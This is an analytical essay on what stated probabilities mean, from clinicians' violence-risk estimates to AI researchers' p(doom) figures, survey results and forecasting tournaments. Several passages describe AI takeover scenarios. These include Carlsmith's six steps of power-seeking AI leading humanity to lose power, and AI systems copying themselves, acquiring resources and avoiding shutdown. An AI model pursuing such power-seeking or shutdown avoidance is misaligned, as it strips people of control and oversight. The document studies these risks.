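Individual students switched at very different points, from 30 to 90 percent on the 0–100 scale, so the group's average formed a smooth curve. Other averages, including the payments in the arsenic study, call for caution because a gradual rise could come from many people who each jump at a different point.

Still, people gave different probabilities to patients on the same side of the threshold, and the order of the patients was almost the same whichever scale they used. For the eight patients that the clinicians rated, the average ratings on the two scales had a correlation of 0.99. A clinician who gives one patient 10 percent and another 20 percent therefore probably does think the second is more likely to be violent, even if neither figure is reliable.

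Coercion didn't depend only on danger to others. Students who used the 0–100 scale would have coerced about 30 percent of the patients they considered not dangerous, perhaps because they worried that patients with delusions would harm themselves. The label "dangerous" also varied less than the probability, but Slovic and Monahan didn't want clinicians to return to the label alone. One patient's average probability was 52 percent on one scale and 27 percent on the other, and they thought a court should care which was closer to the truth. They recommended basing probabilities on how often similar patients had actually become violent.

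### "20 percent" and "20 out of 100"

Clinicians also react to the format of a number they are given. In a study from 2000, Slovic, Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. Some read that 20 out of every 100 such patients commit a violent act after release, and others read that the patient had a 20 percent chance of committing one. UXmatters' *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (2011) reports that 41 percent of those who read "20 out of 100" refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21 percent of those who read "20 percent."

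In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues attribute the difference to frequencies being easier to visualise than percentages. "Twenty out of 100" may bring to mind 20 violent people, while "20 percent" describes one patient who will probably be harmless. In other research, people often found "1 in 10" more worrying than either "10 in 100" or "10 percent," so picturing a single victim may increase the worry.

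Someone who treats 20 percent as an estimate and compares it with a fixed threshold would decide the same way in either format. The gap between 41 and 21 percent suggests that at least one in five of these clinicians would have decided differently if they had read the same risk in the other format.

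## What do people who give figures for AI catastrophe say the figures mean?

Many AI researchers have stated a p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some have also explained what they want listeners to do with the number, and they don't agree.

### Five percent as an emergency

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. On their web page of experts' quotations, If Anyone Builds It, they come close to saying that even a small stated probability means the danger is serious enough to act on. They think even a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would justify shutting down the field. They don't vouch for the accuracy of anyone's figures, but they want readers to take them as experts' reports of "a genuine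 emergency."

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put her own chance of dying from AI before 2100 at "like 20 percent or something." Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, put the chance of doom at 70 percent. A reader who takes such figures only as claims that the danger is serious enough to act on will treat the two as making the same claim. That reading suits Krakovna, who was speaking off the top of her head, but it misses part of what Kokotajlo meant. He added that people who say less than about 20 percent are being very unreasonable. If he had meant only that the danger warranted action, he would have had no reason to object to someone who said 10 percent.

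Yudkowsky and Soares care about the size of some numbers too. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999 percent confident. On their page, they correct him and call that an insane degree of confidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to p(doom) itself, because a single probability doesn't show what the speaker expects people to do about the danger. Suppose two people both say 60 percent. Nadia thinks disaster is that likely whatever governments do. Omar thinks a treaty would cut the risk to 5 percent, but that governments almost certainly won't sign one. Omar's view is a strong argument for a treaty, while Nadia's gives no reason to want one. If listeners assume that everyone who says "60 percent" agrees with Nadia, they may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer several probabilities,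 each assuming a different response.

They also complain that people in Silicon Valley exchange p(doom) figures casually and forget that the figures include the chance of their own deaths.

### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Some researchers give only a range. In 2023 an interviewer said his own p(doom) was between 10 and 90 percent, and Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he would probably give the same range. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered a question about human extinction from badly made AI with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

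Leike's range is a stronger claim than that a disaster could happen, because it excludes a 1 percent chance as well as a 99 percent one. It justifies any precaution that is worth taking at a risk below 10 percent. He would have to narrow it to settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 40 percent.

Legg's answer is closer to the possibility reading. He put "maybe" in front of both figures, so they aren't firm limits, and he seems to have mentioned them mainly to show how little anyone knew. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even the lower figure an obvious cause for extreme alarm, yet Legg went on building AI.

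### Hinton's two numbers

In 2024 Hinton said he actually put the existential risk above 50 percent, but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. Instead he gives 10 to 20 percent, which takes account of the opinions of everybody he knows.

It can be sensible to change an estimate because well-informed people disagree with it. Someone who starts at 60 percent, learns that equally capable colleagues say 10 percent, and comes down to 25 percent now has a credence of 25 percent. But Hinton said he still thought the risk was above 50 percent. If we define a credence by the bet a person would consider fair, his is above 50 percent, and the figure of 10 to 20 percent is closer to a summary of what the people he knows think.

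The difference between Hinton's two figures could affect a decision. If both refer to extinction, his own figure is above Charles Jones's 29 percent limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that makes people rich and doubles their lifespans, while the adjusted figure is below it.

Adjusted figures can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. Suppose five experts privately put the risk at 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent, an average of 20 percent. If each moves halfway to the average before speaking, the public hears 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15. The average is still 20 percent, but the highest figure is now less than three times the lowest instead of six times. If they move all the way, all five say 20 percent, although none of them reached that figure alone.

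Hinton doesn't claim much precision for his numbers. In an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and said "these numbers are all just gut feelings." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. A gut feeling can still be an estimate, but there is little point in arguing over whether Hinton's should be 15 or 20 percent.

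In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was calling 10 percent a respectable opinion, which he could do even if his own figure were still above 50 percent.

### Christiano's separate figures

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, published a set of probabilities in 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows how some of them are related, and *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the last figure in this table.

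| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| AI that humans built takes over | 15% |
| AI that other AI built takes over later | 7% |
| Most people die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano used "powerful" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeovers can account for at most 22 of the 46 percentage points in the last row, so more than half of the danger he saw to humanity's future came from something else. Of the 20 points for mass death, 9 don't involve a takeover. His figures make sense only as estimates, because all six are above 5 percent, and someone who cared only about that threshold could have said in one sentence that the risks exceed it.

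Paul Christiano's figures are rough. He told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. The gap between his estimates of 20 and 22 percent is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between 11 and 46 percent probably is.

He also gave the kind of conditional figure that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. His 15 percent assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover, and he thought the chance would be more like 50 percent if nobody tried. On those numbers, the efforts he expected would remove about 70 percent of the risk from AI that humans build.

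### "Meaningful risk" and "high risk"

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of AI causing a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a footnote, he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs and a way of "communicating roughly how big I think the problem is," and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

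The speaker's own words present the figure as an estimate of the risk. But he also made a claim about a threshold when he wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level." He gave no number for that level, though it must be lower than the risk he expected.

His new job may have influenced his choice of words. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where he posted the statement, thought that being a director had probably softened his tone, but still found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Vague words like "meaningful" allow that kind of diplomacy, and without the footnote readers could have taken the phrase to mean 1 percent or 30 percent.

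Two months later, Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He found it hard to say what "high" meant. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as possible, and he hoped that governments would slow them down.

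In Dianne Berry's study, people took "high risk" to mean 40 to 50 percent. That is close to Christiano's coin flip but about three times the 15 percent he had given in September for the same period, when he was allowing for whatever people might do. Someone who heard only the lecture's opening sentence couldn't tell which of his two figures he meant.

Christiano also said in the lecture that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident," which implies a number without stating one. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. For an AI accident to be a more likely cause of death than cancer, its lifetime probability has to be above 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, cancer would cause a quarter of the remaining 80 percent of deaths, which is also 20 percent of the total.

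Christiano gave more figures on a podcast the following week. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." The headline says "about 10%," but Christiano was choosing between two round numbers. His September estimate of 4 percent was arguably already closer to 10 percent in relative terms, since 4 is four times 1 and 10 is two and a half times 4. His estimate may well have risen, particularly as he said the risk would be significantly above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions, but the quotation alone doesn't show that it did.

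At the lectures, Christiano also mentioned "maybe 20 percent" for the next year, Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. That figure was for the chance that AI problems stop you living normally because you are dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage, which covers more than a takeover. Wilkins's article opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so," but Christiano's coin-flip estimate was for three years, and only if companies went as fast as they could. An estimate isn't much use to a listener who doesn't know its outcome, period and assumptions.

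On the podcast, Christiano also said he wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was good enough to prevent theft, which he thought would take at least months and possibly a year. He wanted this partly because, if a company slowed down later for safety, an adversary who had stolen its methods could race ahead. The case for this pause therefore depends on how easy the methods are to steal as well as on the chance of a takeover.

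### Figures given under protest

In September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he said "I really hate that term," then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well."

Those two figures add up to 100 percent, which excludes a future that is merely disappointing. Amodei was presumably speaking loosely and didn't mean to rule one out. He also didn't say that "really, really badly" meant extinction, and a lasting dictatorship would surely qualify too. A year later, Axios listed his 25 percent alongside Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction. Listing such figures together can be misleading, because people may give the outcomes very different probabilities. In 2023, Christiano's probability for a ruined future was more than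 twice his probability for mass death.

Other people avoid committing themselves in different ways. In an essay read on the SSC Podcast (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander said that he went back and forth more than he could justify, but "if you force me to give an estimate it's probably around 33%." He added that it was very plausible that we die but more likely that we survive, a description that would fit 25 or 40 percent just as well. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, told Axios that any guess is a wild one, and said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That still sets an upper limit on his probability, at least for anyone with a figure for nuclear war.

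Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent while running a company that builds advanced AI. In July 2025, after releasing a new model, he said AI would most likely be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the thought that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Musk evidently didn't take 20 percent as a reason to stop. People can agree on what danger a figure measures and still disagree about whether it is high enough to require action, so reading every expert's figure as a call for action misrepresents some of them.

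### The resignation that made the numbers famous

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He gave no percentage, but wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives."

Evan Hubinger gave a figure the next day. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as agreeing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with what people want. The Next Web noted that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Axios, in its guide to how AI could kill everyone, described the researchers' warnings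 as an admission of a "non-zero chance," which is accurate but would also describe a chance of one in a trillion.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade," Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the size of the audience is not evidence that 10 percent is right.

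Politicians saw a reason to act but proposed different measures. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. A 10 percent risk could justify one of these measures and not another.

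Coxon mainly appealed to other researchers at AI companies, whom he urged to "call for different conditions." In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that such vague warnings would lead to "terrible policy." Their complaint is partly fair, because a claim that a catastrophe is likely enough to act on is incomplete unless it names an action. But Coxon could reasonably reply that someone can report a danger without knowing how to fix it.

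Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. If so, the figures are advertising, and it hardly matters whether the speaker means 10 percent or 20. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. This is a good defence for Coxon, but not for Hubinger, who still worked there.

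Wilkins made a different accusation against Christiano that November, asking why researchers who believe such warnings aren't "ripping the wires out of the walls." The usual answer, which is also convenient for people who want to keep their jobs, is that if one company stops, its competitors carry on. A company that stops alone removes only a small fraction of the risk, so the probability of catastrophe may have to be far higher to justify stopping alone than to justify an agreement that binds everyone.

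The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the estimate but still wants action. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he writes that he doesn't believe agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he thinks that agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks, and that run unsupervised for days, will cause serious harm, and that companies could stop developing them with almost no loss of revenue. If he is right about the revenue, even a small chance of a much lesser disaster would justify stopping that work.

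## Do AI figures such as 10 percent behave like threshold markers?

Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano have explained what their figures mean, but most people who give a probability of AI catastrophe do so in a survey, without explanation. Researchers can still test what these people mean by asking the same question in a different format, asking about a narrower catastrophe, looking at which numbers people choose, and comparing those numbers with the policies the same people want. At least some of these tests should give different results for an estimate than for a claim that the danger is serious enough to act on.

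### Percentages and odds

Someone who estimates a risk at 5 percent should say roughly "1 in 20" when asked for odds. But if people choose a number to show that a danger is serious, they will pick whatever looks serious on the scale they are given. Changing the scale may then change their number a lot without changing their view about whether to act, much as happened with Slovic and Monahan's clinicians.

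The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 led to a similar experiment with the public. The tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters," people with a strong record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI.

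The institute then surveyed the same sample again, this time giving ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. It asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X." The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

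Hardly anyone could have had a firm estimate that stayed the same across both surveys. But the experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it doesn't show why the answers fell. Learning the odds of dying from lightning may have made people realise that 2 percent is 6,000 times as high. The format may also have mattered, because we tend to see percentages used for elections and odds for lotteries. To separate the two effects, the institute could give one group the rare examples as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning) and another group odds with only common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

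Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview that his team repeated the survey without the lowest examples (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger couldn't tell whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just meant that the risk was very low.

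If respondents meant that, their answers fit the possibility reading better than the threshold reading. Someone who wanted to call AI extinction a danger worth acting on would hardly say it was a hundred times less likely than being killed by lightning. The institute would also have to ask people whether they wanted anything done about the danger, and check whether that answer changed with the odds. Karger said that people's beliefs about what to do might vary a lot with the format or not at all.

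Karger also recounted what Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a *New York Times* podcast. In his paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist about extinction by AI. Asked whether she meant there was no chance of it, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." She apparently meant the figure to be reassuring, though it is five times the tournament experts' median.

### Would experts shift as much?

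As of September 2024, nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. The effect would probably be smaller for them, because many of the experts had settled views before the tournament began and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But the public's figure for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, so even a much smaller effect could still be large. If the experts' 3 percent fell by a factor of 6,000, a hundredth as much, it would be 1 in 200,000.

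Some evidence exists on how AI researchers respond to a change in question format, though it concerns dates rather than the risk of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some researchers were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by particular years, and their answers implied that it would take 34 years to reach 50 percent.

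Comparing a factor of two with a factor of 600,000 isn't fair, because small probabilities can vary by a factor of 600,000 and sensible dates can't. Grace and colleagues think a milder version of the public's shift might affect their own respondents. They also point out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, and so seem unlikely to cut them drastically after seeing a few examples.

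### When the narrower danger gets the higher number

A catastrophe can't be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all. People's estimates should follow this rule at least roughly, but people who use a number to show how alarming something sounds might break it, because a specific story is often more alarming than a general one.

AI Impacts asked randomly chosen groups of researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." It asked one group about "future AI advances" as the cause, and another about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." The first cause includes the second, and also covers people deliberately using AI to kill everyone. In 2023 it asked a third group about future AI advances causing this outcome within 100 years.

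| Cause in the question | Year of survey | Respondents | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In both years, the median answer for the narrower danger was twice that for the broader one. No researcher saw more than one of these questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, though the result looks like strong evidence against reading the figures as estimates. Most researchers would probably have noticed the inconsistency if they had answered both questions together.

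Rounding also exaggerates the gap. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave 10 percent or more on each of the three questions in 2023. The 51.4 percent must be for the question about control, because the other two had medians of 5. That question's median of 10 therefore depends on a thin majority, and it would have dropped below 10 if ten of the 661 researchers had answered 5 percent instead of 10.

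The averages are less sensitive to this, and they differ much less, at 19.4 and 16.2 percent. Given the spread of the answers and the size of the groups, chance alone would still produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably raised the answers a little. "Inability to control" suggests how the catastrophe might happen, and some researchers may not have thought of that when they read only "future AI advances."

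An answer that rough can still be an estimate. The same survey contains a much larger inconsistency on a subject unrelated to danger. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and there is no reason to read the later one as a call for action. The researchers seem to have had no settled answer to either question and to have made one up when asked. They may well have done the same when asked about extinction.

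### Fives and tens

We'd expect a few familiar figures to recur whether people used numbers only to say that AI is dangerous enough to act on or to give rough estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is somewhere between 8 and 13 percent, for example, will usually say 10.

The researchers' answers seem to cluster on round numbers. The medians for all three extinction questions are exactly 5 or 10 percent. The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points for the broad question, 29 for the question about control and 19.9 for the one with a time limit. These ranges most likely run from 1 to 20 percent, 1 to 30 percent and 0.1 to 20 percent, which would put the upper and lower quartiles on round numbers too.

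When answers cluster, the median can stay the same even though opinions have changed. In another question, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better than people, and to divide 100 percent among possible outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the average fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent.

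Participants in the tournament could also have copied a number from their background material on AI, which listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5 percent. But the AI experts' median was 6 percent at the start and 3 percent at the end, so they didn't just settle on 5. Among individual superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 participants put the chance of extinction by AI at exactly zero. Some of them may have thought it impossible, while others may have rounded down a very small number.

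### How "at least 10 percent" becomes a threshold

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues highlight that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers "gave at least a 10% chance" to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues chose the 10 percent cutoff after the researchers had given their probabilities. None of those researchers had said that 10 percent was a level that called for action.

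The choice of threshold changes the impression that the same answers give. On the question about good and bad outcomes, 58 percent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, which Grace and colleagues call "nontrivial." About 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent, and about 10 percent gave it at least 25 percent. A campaigner could accurately report that most AI researchers see a nontrivial chance of disaster, and so could an opponent who reported that about nine in ten put the chance below 25 percent.

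It also matters whether the count includes people who answered exactly 10 percent. Grace and colleagues label their chart "10% or higher" but describe the same results in the text as "greater than 10%." *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a report on a smaller survey of experts, also describes the result as roughly 40 percent of respondents giving more than a 10 percent chance. This slip would be harmless if answers were spread evenly, but not if many people answered exactly 10 percent. For example, if 40 of 100 people give 10 percent or more, and 15 of them say exactly 10, only 25 give more than 10 percent.

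Lina Khan's optimistic estimate of 15 percent would place her among the alarmed under either threshold. Someone who meant "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out" can therefore be counted in a headline about how many people see a serious risk.

### Do people with different numbers want different things?

If people give a figure only to call for action, those who want more action should give higher figures, and those who agree about what to do should have little reason to argue over the number. Different estimates can support the same yes-or-no policy, but they should matter when people decide how much to do.

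In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent, which was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

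Many of the sceptics still considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die, because both were over the threshold of being "too damn high."

The second sceptic states the threshold reading's main idea almost exactly. But this person treats 1 and 25 percent as different estimates that are both above the threshold, so the numbers themselves aren't threshold claims. Both remarks also concern a 1 percent risk, about eight times the sceptics' median of 0.12 percent, so they don't show that the typical sceptic thought a 0.12 percent risk justified the policies the concerned group wanted.

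The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. They could support the same safety research, but someone who expects the danger centuries from now has less reason to stop AI development this year. Karger guessed that such groups might agree on policies like making AI companies liable for harm.

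In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, although the experts' estimate for AI extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups may simply have decided that AI was important, but the superforecasters' choice also fits their own estimates, since they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. When participants divided $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first. They also thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, at 4 percent compared with about 2 percent.

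### Wanting more safety research without a higher number

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an AI Impacts survey in which the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent probability, and 48 percent of researchers wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median was still 5 percent, but 70 percent wanted more priority for safety research. If researchers had been using the probability to express how much action they wanted, the median should have risen. Since 2022, support for prioritizing safety research has risen slightly while the average probability has fallen.

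The researchers were split on a more drastic step. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose slower than the current speed, 38 percent chose faster, and the rest chose no change. So most of them wanted more safety research but only about a third preferred a slowdown. That makes sense if safety research costs little and therefore has a low action threshold. (The survey also defined safety research broadly enough to include work on bias, so some of the 70 percent may not have had extinction in mind.)

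Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his and Yudkowsky's book. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the talk were matched, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 percent.

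This is roughly what we'd expect if nearly everyone was over their threshold before the talk. Only 57 percent of the audience had put the risk at 40 percent or higher beforehand, so at least a third already agreed with the statement while putting the risk below 40 percent. But agreement had little room to rise from 93 percent. The share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent, which suggests that people who became more worried also felt more strongly about acting. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker afterwards.

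The survey's answer options also built in an interpretation. People had to choose from seven labelled ranges. The lowest, "under 5%," was labelled "very unlikely or impossible" and would have included both the public's estimates, 2 percent and 1 in 30 million. Someone who thought a 3 percent chance was an emergency had to choose the same answer as someone who dismissed the idea entirely.

### The leaders with a median of 25 percent

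In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey about risks and priorities. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

All 59 were therefore at or above the 5 percent that Yudkowsky and Soares consider more than enough to justify shutting down the field. Yet the 59 disagreed about what their own community should do more of. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average answer for work on AI systems seizing power was −0.14, slightly in favour of spending less. For work on people using AI to seize power, the average was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more.

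They may still have been worried about AI takeover. The survey asked about changes from current spending, and their community already puts a lot of effort into that danger, so they may have thought the next million dollars would achieve more elsewhere. Those who gave even odds that AI would be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on AI takeover, while those who expected this later leaned towards spending less.

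Nobody could have predicted these priorities from the figure of 25 percent. The organisers compared the answers about spending with people's expected dates rather than with their risk estimates, so it isn't clear whether those who said 5 percent had different spending priorities from those who said 95 percent. The respondents may not have been estimating the same event. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

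### Carlsmith's six steps

Some figures are plainly estimates because their authors show how they calculated them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that he first made public in April 2021. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

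- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically in the world: 65 percent.
- People have strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use: 40 percent.
- Some of the systems people use seek power in ways that do great damage: 65 percent.
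- This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power: 40 percent.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joseph Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps and gets about 5 percent. A critic can change any of the six and recalculate the total. Raising the third from 40 to 80 percent, for instance, gives about 10 percent. Carlsmith would not have needed the steps if he had wanted only to say that the danger was serious.

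In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He revised the number after further thought, as people do with estimates. But the new figure is only a lower bound at a round number, so readers learn much less from it than from the original calculation.

Carlsmith points out several weaknesses in his calculation. People are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, and twelve give 28 percent. Using too few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. A catastrophe could also happen without all six of his steps, so his overall figure is a lower bound even if the probability for every step is right. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly."

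### A disagreement that lasted

In private forecasts at the start of the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. After months of discussion, the medians had fallen to 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

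Both groups already wanted to put more money into AI risk than into any other, yet they kept arguing about whether the chance was 3 percent or a fraction of 1 percent, presumably because they thought the size of the number mattered. If the numbers had meant only "this deserves action," they could have stopped once they agreed on that.

The superforecasters' figures for different dates also look like estimates. Their median for extinction by AI was 0.0001 percent by 2030, 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100. When they assumed that people would build AI able to transform society by 2070, their figure for 2100 more than quadrupled. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics said they would raise their figure from about 0.1 to 1 percent if an independent evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. People who say in advance which evidence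 would change their number, and by how much, are treating it as a measure of likelihood.

The estimates may not be accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they wouldn't face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The tournament also asked participants to guess each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the one-fifth of experts who guessed best put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1.1 percent, while the one-fifth who guessed worst put it at 32 percent. This may mean that people who understand the arguments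 on both sides end up less worried, or only that people with unusual views wrongly assume that others share them.

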